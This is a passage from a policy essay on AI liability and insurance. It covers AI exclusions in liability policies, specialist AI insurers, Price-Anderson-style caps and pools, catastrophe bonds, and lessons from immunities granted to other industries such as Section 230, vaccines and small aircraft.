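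| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Loadings for uncertainty may be too high for small companies |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society finds acceptable | Some systems produce harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Clear and stable law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

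The association calls its ratings subjective and open to debate. The ratings also cover businesses that use generative AI. A frontier developer is harder to insure, because its model could fail for all its users at once.

Cristian Trout, a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, thinks people overstate the problem of missing data. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk lacks a claims history, and that testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody could do with a nuclear reactor. Even so, nuclear insurers estimated by the 1970s that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. That turned out to be roughly right, whereas the estimate in the latest government report at the time was once in 20,000. Trout is more worried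 about the speed of change, since tests of last year's model may reveal little about this year's.

The checklist can also obscure that a risk may be partly insurable. An insurer that would never cover the whole $2 billion loss of the 400 factories might cover the first $25 million.

### Exclusions and new policies in 2026

Businesses usually carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure other people or damage their property. Most current policies don't mention generative AI, so they probably cover it by default, which the industry calls silent cover. According to CSIS, a July 2026 report from AIUC and its partners put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Customers who rely on silent cover can lose in court, as Meta did in February 2026, when a Delaware judge decided that over 20 insurers had no obligation to defend the company against claims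 about social media addiction.

Insurers can now use standard wording to exclude AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for much of the American market, has an exclusion for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. It also cites reporting by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. In July the office's parent company, Verisk, was considering a further exclusion for AI agents.

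The insurer W.R. Berkley submitted one of the broadest filings, seeking to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover if a claimant alleged that AI was involved, even falsely. AIG obtained the option to exclude generative AI but says it has no current plans to use it. The approvals therefore allow insurers to add exclusions when policies come up for renewal, but don't indicate how many customers have already lost cover.

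CSIS also relies on a chart that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The chart is weak evidence that insurers are retreating, because the Geneva Association adapted it from a 2023 document by the broker Aon, which predates the new exclusions. It also counts combinations that nobody would expect, such as cover for a product recall in an employment policy. Cover for bodily injury and damage to physical property, the harms that matter most to strangers, was still available under general and product liability policies.

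An AI exclusion in an insurance policy can reduce what victims collect without changing who is liable. The logistics company whose agent wrecked the 400 factories had $50 million in assets and insurance combined. If $40 million of that was a general liability policy with an AI exclusion, the factories could collect only $10 million from the company.

Specialist policies fill a small part of the gap. The table combines details from the Geneva Association and CSIS.

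| Insurer | What it covers | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Losses when a model performs below an agreed level | Its experts examine the model, and the price depends on the error rate |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages from AI errors and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| AIUC | AI agents certified against its own safety standard | Up to $50 million, with outside tests every quarter |
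| AXA XL | Tampered training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for a customer's own models, not services such as ChatGPT |
| PICC (China) | Generated content that infringes copyright, portrait rights or reputation | Only negligence or error, with the first claim made during the policy period |

Some of these conditions address information asymmetry. Munich Re can price cover for a model it has examined, and AIUC sees new test results every three months. But even AIUC's maximum cover of $50 million would pay for only 2.5% of the factories' loss.

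#### What the frontier developers carry

OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. That is a fifth of what Anthropic is paying from its own funds to settle the copyright case, and 1% of the losses in the previous section's hypothetical $30 billion catastrophe. An executive at Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, said the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover the companies that provide these models.

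Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can set aside money for claims and buy reinsurance, but any risk it keeps stays within the same group of companies. Trout adds that captives are not independent enough to restrain their parents.

Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A start-up that pays $60,000 a year could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI for most failures, however large its loss. The cap does not bind people outside the contract, who can still sue OpenAI or the start-up for the full amount. Deployers therefore have good reason to want insurance, but insurers are preparing to exclude AI.

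### From "uninsurable" to "immune"

Many companies cannot operate without insurance, because their customers and lenders demand proof of it. In 2012 the United States and its allies stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they limited terrorism cover or stopped offering it. Trout writes that this halted major construction projects, because bank loans often required the cover. A legislator could reason that liability nobody will insure effectively bans an activity, and that only immunity would lift the ban.

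CSIS accepts the first part of this argument and calls uninsurable activities "effectively prohibited" for many businesses. But its main proposals are shared incident data, licensed verifiers and a public backstop for catastrophes. It does treat an Ohio bill as a template for verification laws, although the bill would make verified companies very hard to sue, because claimants would need clear and convincing evidence that the company engaged in intentional misconduct or deceived the verifier. Fathom, which developed this approach to verification, sponsored the CSIS paper.

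The analogy with tankers does not fit frontier developers well. OpenAI and Anthropic keep operating even though their insurance covers far less than the claims against them, because investors are willing to bear the rest. A small deployer, by contrast, may have to stop using AI if it loses its cover. But immunity for the developer would not make the deployer insurable, and it would leave the deployer as the only company the victims could sue.

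Immunity also doesn't make the loss easier to insure. If the developer owed nothing for the damage to the 400 factories, much of the $2 billion would fall on the factories' property insurers, who would face the same correlated claims. They could respond by excluding AI too, and the factory owners would then be unable to recover those losses from either the developer or their insurers.

A better economic argument for limiting liability is that developers' liability insurance covers some losses that many injured people's own health or property insurance already covers. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase this duplication and that consumers would pay for it through higher prices. As a hypothetical example, if strict liability prevented $40 more in expected injury per customer each year than negligence, but insurance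 costs added $60 to the price, customers would be better off under negligence.

This argument supports choosing negligence over strict liability, not immunity. It is also weaker for third parties, since a factory owner who never buys the AI product doesn't pay the $60 but still benefits from the extra safety. And if a health insurer can reclaim its payments from the developer, the two policies overlap less than they seem.

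#### What a refusal to insure shows

A refusal to insure is useful information, but it does not always mean that the activity is likely to cause too much harm, as some people assume. In the example with 1,000 companies, the expected loss was $10 million in both cases, and the shared model was more expensive to insure only because its failures happened at the same time. Insurers also refuse when they know too little about the risk. CSIS quotes a complaint by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that restricted access to frontier models leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

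Insurers may refuse to cover an activity because it is dangerous, because many losses could occur at once, or because they know too little about the risk, so a refusal doesn't prove that the activity does more harm than good. But each of these is a reason to look more closely at an AI model before releasing it widely, and immunity would give the developer less reason to do that.

Insurers also need liability to price risk. A draft report by California's working group on frontier models suggested that incentives to insure could make companies bear more of the costs they impose on society. Weil and Arnold (2025) reply in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability would "cease to accurately track risk", even if the state required companies to buy it.

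For example, the monitoring team from the previous section costs $50 million a year and cuts expected annual harm from $120 million to $30 million. If an insurer covered all of this harm under strict liability and could check that the team existed, the team would save it $90 million a year in expected claims, so it could offer the developer a discount well above the team's cost. If the developer were immune, expected claims would be zero with or without the team, so the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount. Under a shield like the one in SB 3444, the insurer could owe money for a $900 million accident but might owe nothing for a $2 billion one.

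Granting immunity because insurers lack data would also make the shortage worse. Insurers learn what accidents cost from the claims they pay, and a developer that owes nothing has no liability claims for them to pay.

Legislators might not have to wait long for an insurance market. Sharkey and Abraham predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that policies that don't mention AI already cover AI liability, and that cyber insurance also started small but is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. Their prediction is plausible for everyday failures such as a chatbot's bad advice. It is less convincing for a catastrophe that hits thousands of customers at once, and the new exclusions remove the implicit coverage they rely on. According to CSIS, cyber insurance also took about twenty years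 to mature.

### Do insurers make companies safer?

Even when developers are liable, insurance can make them less careful through moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives two conditions under which insurers still reduce harm. The company would have to take too little care even without insurance, and the insurer's efforts must increase care by more than moral hazard reduces it.

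Insurers can reduce risk by leaving part of each loss with the insured company, charging less for good precautions, monitoring the company, requiring safety standards and refusing to pay after gross negligence. They may also pay for research. A homeowner who fireproofs her house gets nothing for protecting her neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from every house that doesn't catch fire. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, and least with small product failures, which those customers already punish by going elsewhere.

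Frontier developers seem to meet the first condition. They take less care because they are racing each other, because competitors can copy their safety research, and because they couldn't pay for the largest disasters. Trout adds that a disaster at one company could turn the public against the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident helped turn it against nuclear power, yet each company would prefer its competitors to pay for prevention. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company that races hardest may be the one that underestimates the danger most.

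The second condition depends on the customer, the kind of risk, the insurer and the structure of the market, and Trout does not expect today's market to meet it. He prefers a single specialised insurer that covers a few large developers against catastrophes only. Ideally it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for its competitors' accidents, so it would have a reason to insist on inspections. The law would probably have to make developers buy the cover.

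With so few members, a mutual could not spread the cost of a catastrophe very far. Trout accepts that pooling works badly for such risks and values the mutual mainly for its modelling and monitoring. Its members might also use the mutual to keep out a new competitor. Trout notes that American insurers are partially exempt from antitrust law, but that a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude an AI company.

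Trout thinks even crude premiums would help. An insurer that cannot judge a developer's precautions could still charge more for each extra copy of an agent the developer deploys. This would discourage gradual growth in the number of agents, which negligence law rarely examines.

#### The record of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and give discounts to companies that used them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that the market grew but insurers mostly didn't give those discounts.

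Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires instead of inspecting networks. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so better security did little to lower them. Insurers also had poor data, because companies kept many incidents quiet and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply.

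Insurers have sometimes reduced liability without reducing harm. Trout describes cases in which insurers' lawyers kept investigators from sharing findings with the hacked company, because a written account of its mistakes might help claimants. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. He recommends disclosure rules and, for catastrophes, liability without proof of fault, under which there would be less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness.

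Cyber insurers have made some progress. Trout reports that they now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some required controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making such controls common. Companies had other reasons to adopt them, though, so a fair test of insurers' effect would compare breaches at similar companies with and without insurance.

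Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat these failures, because AI systems are even harder to assess than networks and insurers competing for a growing market will avoid expensive inspections. Their prediction seems likely to hold for the thousands of businesses that use AI, but it is less certain for frontier developers. A single specialised insurer with only a few customers could afford to examine each one closely and would not have to compete on price.

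Trout disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff but, like them, wants policy to support this market through transparency requirements and shared incident data. Schwarcz and Wolff go further and say that only rules imposed before harm occurs, such as mandatory audits and tests, are likely to change how companies protect their models.

An insurer also needs enough of its own money at risk to make safety measures worth requiring. If a developer has $300 million of cover, the $50 million monitoring team lowers the insurer's expected payment by only 0.3% of $300 million, or $900,000 a year. The insurer's savings would match the team's cost only if the cover reached about $16.7 billion, more than 50 times the cover OpenAI reportedly has. The insurer could still make the team a condition of the policy, but the developer would probably rather give up the policy.

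## Caps, compulsory insurance and public funds for the largest losses

Insurers are unlikely to sell developers enough cover for a catastrophe, but a legislature has options between immunity and a debt that no developer could pay. It can require companies to buy as much insurance as insurers will sell, make the whole industry share the next layer of losses, and cap total liability. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power. Several writers want to adapt it for AI.

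### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a loss

Suppose an accident at one American reactor does $20 billion of damage to people and property outside the plant. The table shows who would pay, using the amounts in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
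| Surcharge | The same owners, 5% more | About $750 million |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | The remaining $3.7 billion |

A single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the compulsory insurance. The average plant paid about $1.5 million for it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so people living near a plant cannot claim for one on their home insurance.

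Reactor owners pay nothing into the industry pool until an accident uses up the first $500 million. Each then pays at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take until the seventh year. If victims need the money sooner, the regulator can ask Congress to advance it, and the owners repay the Treasury with interest.

The company whose reactor failed owes the pool $158 million, about 1% of the total and the same amount as a company in another state that did nothing wrong. It also lost a reactor and has a site to clean up, so it still had good reasons to be careful, but the pool added very little to them.

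The act channels claims to the reactor's owner, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its defences, so victims do not need to prove carelessness. The owner can still argue that a victim failed to limit her own losses or deliberately caused the accident. One federal court handles the claims. If total claims may exceed the cap, the court must approve any payments beyond 15% of the cap, which stops early claimants from taking everything.

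If claims from an accident at a large reactor exceed the liability cap, the U.S. Code commits Congress only to review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary". The President must propose at least one compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap. Congress could fund the plan with taxpayers' money or a new tax on reactor owners, or reject it. Although the law doesn't guarantee public money, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which recommends a similar structure for AI, describes the government as paying for this third layer.

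No accident has tested this part of the act. The largest so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, but the insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses after the accident.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor could draw on the industry pool. Compensation for the remaining damage, more than $42 billion, would depend on Congress.

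### What the nuclear cap is worth

Supporters of the act say it gives victims a secure source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not. Critics call the cap a subsidy, which economists measure as the difference between the cost of full insurance and what reactor owners pay for capped insurance.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy that the liability cap gives nuclear power. They used the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the regulator's estimate of how likely the worst accident was, with a statistical curve to estimate the likelihood of other losses. They put the subsidy at $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, falling to $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

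Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a short comment titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The same correction reduces the later figure to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used engineering studies of accidents instead of insurance premiums, and estimated the subsidy from the liability cap, then about $10 billion, at only about $600,000 a year per reactor. The office warned against treating this figure as precise, and the accident probabilities and damages published with it imply a much smaller one.

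The highest estimate since 1988 is therefore about 37 times the lowest, before adjusting for inflation. The gap comes from different readings of the contracts, different caps and, above all, different ways of guessing the odds of an accident that has never happened in the United States. Anthony Heyes later wrote in Regulation magazine (2002) that both academic estimates, including his own, were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". Both estimates depend on somebody at an insurance company knowing the true odds, and he doubted that anyone there did.

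He was sure that the subsidy existed, whatever its size. If the government paid for your car insurance, you would benefit every year, even if you never crashed. A legislature would know even less about the value of a cap for AI, because AI has no long-standing insurance premiums to start from and no equivalent of the engineering studies of reactors.

### Trout's version for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. The developer would be strictly liable for these events up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Its liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue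 the deployer or anyone else.

The 400 factories could then recover their $2 billion from the developer without proving that it had skipped a test, if their loss counted as catastrophic. Hugging Face might also qualify by arguing that an escaped hacking agent could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Under Trout's proposal, the logistics company that let an agent run its network unsupervised would owe the factories nothing, however careless it had been. Trout argues that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That is reasonable as a point about how a model behaves, but the logistics company chose how much access to give it. The proposal also differs from nuclear law, which channels claims to the company running the reactor, whereas Trout would channel them to the company that built the model. The builder and the operator are the same company only when a developer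 runs its own model.

A cap on liability can increase what victims receive if developers must insure up to it. What a company can pay already limits its liability in practice, so Trout would set the cap well above that amount and require insurance to cover the difference. If a developer with $10 billion causes $60 billion of harm, its victims would share $10 billion under unlimited liability without insurance, but $50 billion under a $50 billion cap with full insurance up to it.

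Insurance of $50 billion would be hard to find, and OpenAI reportedly has only $300 million of cover. Trout expects that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers scale back their work rather than take more care. But a cap that matched what insurers now sell would be far below the developer's own assets, and would protect the developer instead of its victims.

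### Does the nuclear model fit AI?

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also draws on nuclear power. It considers this the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but it accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear.

Each reactor's contribution to the nuclear pool can be modest because there are 95 reactors. If five AI developers had to raise the same $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. Paying $24.7 million a year each, they would need more than 120 years, so an AI statute would have to require much larger instalments. The developer that caused the accident might also be bankrupt, which would raise the others' shares to $3.75 billion. The nuclear regulator can secure unpaid premiums against a company's reactor and revenue, but a model's weights would be poor security after the model had caused a disaster.

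Insurers also get less useful data from AI models, which change quickly, than from reactors, which run for decades. But estimates of the reactor subsidy still differ by a factor of 37, so decades of operation have not made the rarest accidents easy to price.

American Nuclear Insurers covers a defined site, and the federal court for that district hears the claims, but an AI system can do damage in many countries at once. The model responsible may also be hard to identify, as when Hugging Face's investigators could not tell which model had attacked the company. If insurers excluded AI catastrophes from ordinary policies, as they exclude nuclear accidents, a victim who couldn't identify the model would have no one to claim from.

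Open models also make it harder to assign responsibility across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model with downloadable weights. The law might hold the local company responsible for bad advice, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. A pool set up by Congress would have to specify whether foreign victims could claim.

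#### Would rivals monitor one another?

Reactor owners have shown that companies in the same industry can police each other. Many of them insure their own property through a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that when a utility's managers once ignored warnings, the institute showed those warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

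AI developers would have a larger financial stake in each other's safety than reactor owners do, since $3 billion is about 19 times what an owner owes per reactor. But they compete for the same customers, which most electric utilities historically did not. An inspector who saw how one laboratory trained its models would learn things its rivals want to know, and a developer might support expensive safety rules mainly to slow a competitor. Independent inspectors bound by confidentiality could reduce both problems.

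The institute's power also depended partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Managers feared the institute's warnings because the commission can close a plant. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous AI model, but it is still only a bill.

### Terrorism, rockets and anti-terrorism technology

Congress has divided large losses differently in other industries. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, commercial insurers must offer cover for terrorist attacks, though customers don't have to buy it. The Treasury pays part of the insurers' losses if an attack causes more than $5 million of damage and the industry loses more than $200 million, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It must later recover some of that money through surcharges on commercial policies. The programme has never had to pay a claim, according to *House Passes Congressman Flood’s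 Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026).

An AI version of the scheme could stop insurers from excluding AI risks from business policies, which would help small deployers. It would do little to make developers more careful, because it would require insurers to offer cover but impose no duties on the company creating the danger.

Space launches come closer to a risk-based system. The Federal Aviation Administration estimates the maximum probable loss to third parties, and the launch company has to show that it could pay that amount, usually by buying insurance. If Congress provides the money, the government covers claims above that amount, up to $1.5 billion plus inflation since 1989, according to the summary of the U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. The company is liable again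 for claims above that limit. No agency can yet make a comparable estimate of the maximum probable loss from a frontier model.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology, such as explosives detectors. The Department of Homeland Security reviews the product and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry, based partly on how much the seller can buy at a reasonable price. If terrorists attack and the product fails to stop them, the seller owes no more than that amount. No public fund covers losses above the cap. If a legislature copied this for AI and set a developer's cap at $300 million, the victims of a catastrophe that caused $30 billion in losses would bear 99% of them.

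| Scheme | Who pays first | Who pays last | What the protected company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | The plant's insurers, then all reactor owners | Victims, unless Congress finds the money | Hold a licence, buy insurance and give up most defences after a severe release |
| Terrorism insurance | Insurers | The Treasury for part of the loss, then policyholders through surcharges | Offer terrorism cover to customers |
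| Space launch | The launch company's insurer, then the government | The launch company | Hold a licence and cover the estimated loss |
| SAFETY Act | The seller's insurer | Victims | Pass a government review and carry the required insurance |

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. An AI developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the company would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount.

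The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want a coupon of 10% to 14%, which covers that 2% plus a premium of four to six times the expected loss for taking an unfamiliar risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

At best, this coverage matches the compulsory insurance for one nuclear plant, and it would cost $50 million a year instead of $1.5 million. According to the proposal, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and investors' confidence. Even $5 billion would cover only a sixth of a $30 billion loss, but the money would be available on the day of the accident, whereas reactor owners would still be paying instalments six years later.

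The bond also has to specify when it pays. A court judgment would be an accurate trigger but might take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the bond might pay when nobody was hurt or fail to pay after a disaster. A third option is to pay once the whole industry's losses pass a threshold, although this makes each developer less responsible for its own accidents.

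Investors in hurricane bonds like that hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. But an AI catastrophe would probably crash the shares of AI companies, so investors in AI catastrophe bonds could lose on their bonds and shares at once. The proposal suggests that they hedge by betting against technology shares, which would add to the cost of holding the bond.

To encourage safety, developers that scored well on an independent index of their precautions would pay a lower coupon. The reward would be small at first. If a perfect score lowered the coupon from 14% to 10%, a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year, far less than the $50 million cost of the monitoring team described earlier. The scores might still influence customers and regulators.

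### What a low cap leaves unpriced

A liability cap works like immunity for the part of a loss above it. A cap at the nuclear level of $16.3 billion would be just below the $16.7 billion a developer needed to have at stake under strict liability for that monitoring team to be worth its cost.

A cap also changes which precautions a developer buys. In another invented example, a model has a 1% chance each year of a $5 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion one. The expected harm is $150 million a year. A solvent developer that is strictly liable up to $20 billion expects to pay only $70 million, and other people bear the remaining $80 million. It can buy either or both of these safeguards:

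| Safeguard | Cost a year | Expected harm prevented | Saving in the developer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the $5 billion accident | $20 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Halves the chance of the $100 billion accident | $30 million | $50 million | $10 million |

The developer buys the first safeguard but not the second, even though the second is better value for society. If taxpayers covered all losses above $20 billion, victims would be much better off, but the developer would make the same choice.

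The government could charge the developer a fee for the cap. A flat fee of $80 million a year would make the developer cover the model's full expected cost, so it might decide not to run the riskiest services. But the developer still wouldn't buy the second safeguard, because the fee would be the same with or without it. If having the safeguard cut the fee to $40 million, the developer would save $50 million in fees and liability, and would buy it.

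Nuclear fees were mostly flat. The U.S. Code sets the basic fee for government indemnity at $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of a reactor's thermal capacity, or $90,000 a year for a 3,000-megawatt reactor before any reductions. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that these fees encouraged care only in choosing a plant's maximum power output.

Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme for AI losses that no private insurer could cover, with a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the computing power used and on a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, about how likely various disasters are. Respondents would receive a bonus for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. To stop a developer from lowering its own fee, the government could ignore its answers when calculating that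 fee. But the developer could still exaggerate the risks to raise its competitors' fees, so Trout wants most respondents to be independent.

The survey might collect what experts know, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. Heyes' criticism of the nuclear estimates applies here too. The survey would be more useful for comparing two developers than for deciding whether the fee should be $8 million or $800 million.

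Tran argues that governments help pay for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents partly because vaccination and electricity benefit everyone, and that the case for publicly underwriting a private technology without such benefits is less clear. A developer could answer that AI will also produce large public benefits, but a legislature would have to decide which uses justify the support. Trout would include an expiry date so that the scheme doesn't last longer than it is needed. That may not be enough, since Congress originally meant Price-Anderson to last ten years and has now extended it to 2065.

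A legislature could require safety measures in return for the cap instead of adjusting the fee. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests security and transparency requirements. Requiring the second safeguard would directly solve the problem in the example, but officials would have to know which safeguards were worth requiring.

The rules would also need an effective penalty. Removing the cap for a developer that broke them would deter a company with $100 billion, but not one whose assets and insurance came to less than the $20 billion cap. The government would need large fines for that company or, as with a nuclear plant, the power to stop it from operating.

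## What immunities given to other industries show

The best argument for default immunity comes from history. Liability can drive a useful product off the market, and the people who would have benefited from it never appear in court. Dean Ball, who proposed the certification scheme described earlier, makes this argument in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He observes that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to tort claims, and says that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media, for example, all have a liability waiver. He gives most weight to software, which he considers the main source of American growth for at least two decades. Software companies rarely lose tort cases, because their licence terms disclaim responsibility, the harm is seldom physical, and it is hard to say how careful a programmer must be. Ball fears that AI will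 end this protection and stop much of the growth.

Ball's examples support something weaker than general immunity. Launch companies must show they can pay the maximum probable loss to third parties. Software, as Ball accepts, never had an immunity statute, apart from the one that protects websites from claims over what users post. The industry grew under default liability, but claims against it were hard to win. A supporter of immunity could reply that AI agents will cause more of the harms that courts compensate than software did, so the same law would cost AI developers more.

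The list also leaves out industries that succeeded without immunity. Carmakers and most drug companies developed their products while facing ordinary product liability claims. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without immunity, and the pandemic provided a rough one. In 2020 and 2021, thirty states shielded businesses from lawsuits over COVID infections. The law professor Betsy Grey reports in *Removing Torts* (2025) that protected and unprotected businesses showed no noticeable difference in recovery. But few people sued over infections, because they could rarely prove where they had caught the virus, so the comparison reveals little about industries that would lose many lawsuits.

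### Four immunities

#### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court decided that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory posts because it controlled its message boards as a publisher would. A service that never removed anything might have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of what other people post and can remove posts it finds objectionable without incurring liability.

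Congress required nothing of online services in return for immunity under Section 230. It hoped that they would police their own sites, and supporters expected them to do so to protect their brands. Services can still be prosecuted under federal criminal law and sued over intellectual property or their own conduct. A Georgia appeals court, for example, held that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a claim over a filter that displayed a driver's speed.

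Online discussion flourished under this rule. But Grey argues that it reduced the incentive to remove harmful posts and can leave victims with nobody to sue, because whoever wrote a post is often impossible to trace. Critics say Congress badly underestimated the harm. Members of both parties now want to change the law, but some Republicans complain that platforms remove too much and some Democrats that they remove too little. Thirty years later the immunity is still largely intact, so legislators should not assume that they can easily correct a broad immunity once an industry has grown up under it.

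AI developers probably cannot rely on Section 230 immunity for what their models write. The immunity does not apply when a platform creates or develops the content in whole or in part, according to *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology.

#### Vaccines and pandemic treatments

The 1986 vaccine act followed a shortage, which the Supreme Court described in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Lawsuits over the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough rose from a total of nine between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Federal health officials asked doctors to postpone older children's boosters so that infants would have enough vaccine.

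Congress limited vaccine manufacturers' liability and created a compensation programme funded by a tax on each dose. Injured people must apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless to receive compensation from it. They can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning, but *Bruesewitz* barred claims that a manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine.

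The act kept childhood vaccines available, but its compensation programme has been less successful. Grey cites research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, another law professor, who argues that the programme has largely failed to speed up decisions.

The PREP Act of 2005 offers victims less. It lets the health secretary grant immunity to those who make or administer vaccines and treatments during a public health emergency, as the secretary did for COVID in March 2020. The immunity covers negligence but not intentional misconduct. A separate fund pays medical costs, lost earnings and a death benefit, but nothing for pain and suffering. Three Democratic senators said the immunity would be "a bag of coal to everyday Americans" without a real compensation programme.

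COVID vaccines arrived within a year, which fits Ball's argument. But the government also funded research and ordered doses in advance, so nobody can tell how much the immunity contributed.

#### Small aircraft

American manufacturers delivered almost 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits over planes that had been flying for decades, though other economic problems contributed. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, a statute of repose, which sets a deadline for suing that runs from the sale of a product, even if nobody has been hurt yet. For most aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats, claims against the manufacturer expire 18 years after delivery. Replacement parts have their own 18-year limit.

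Congress set up no fund for people injured after the deadline. But the deadline does not protect a manufacturer that hid a relevant danger from the aviation regulator, and it does not apply to people outside the plane. If a 30-year-old aircraft crashes into a house, the family inside can sue the manufacturer over the original design, although the passengers cannot. The act therefore preserves the claims of third parties, the group that most AI liability shields would leave worst off.

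Cessna had stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and started again after the act passed. The industry's deliveries rose but stayed far below their 1978 peak. The economy was also growing in the late 1990s, so the act was not the only cause of the increase.

#### Gun makers

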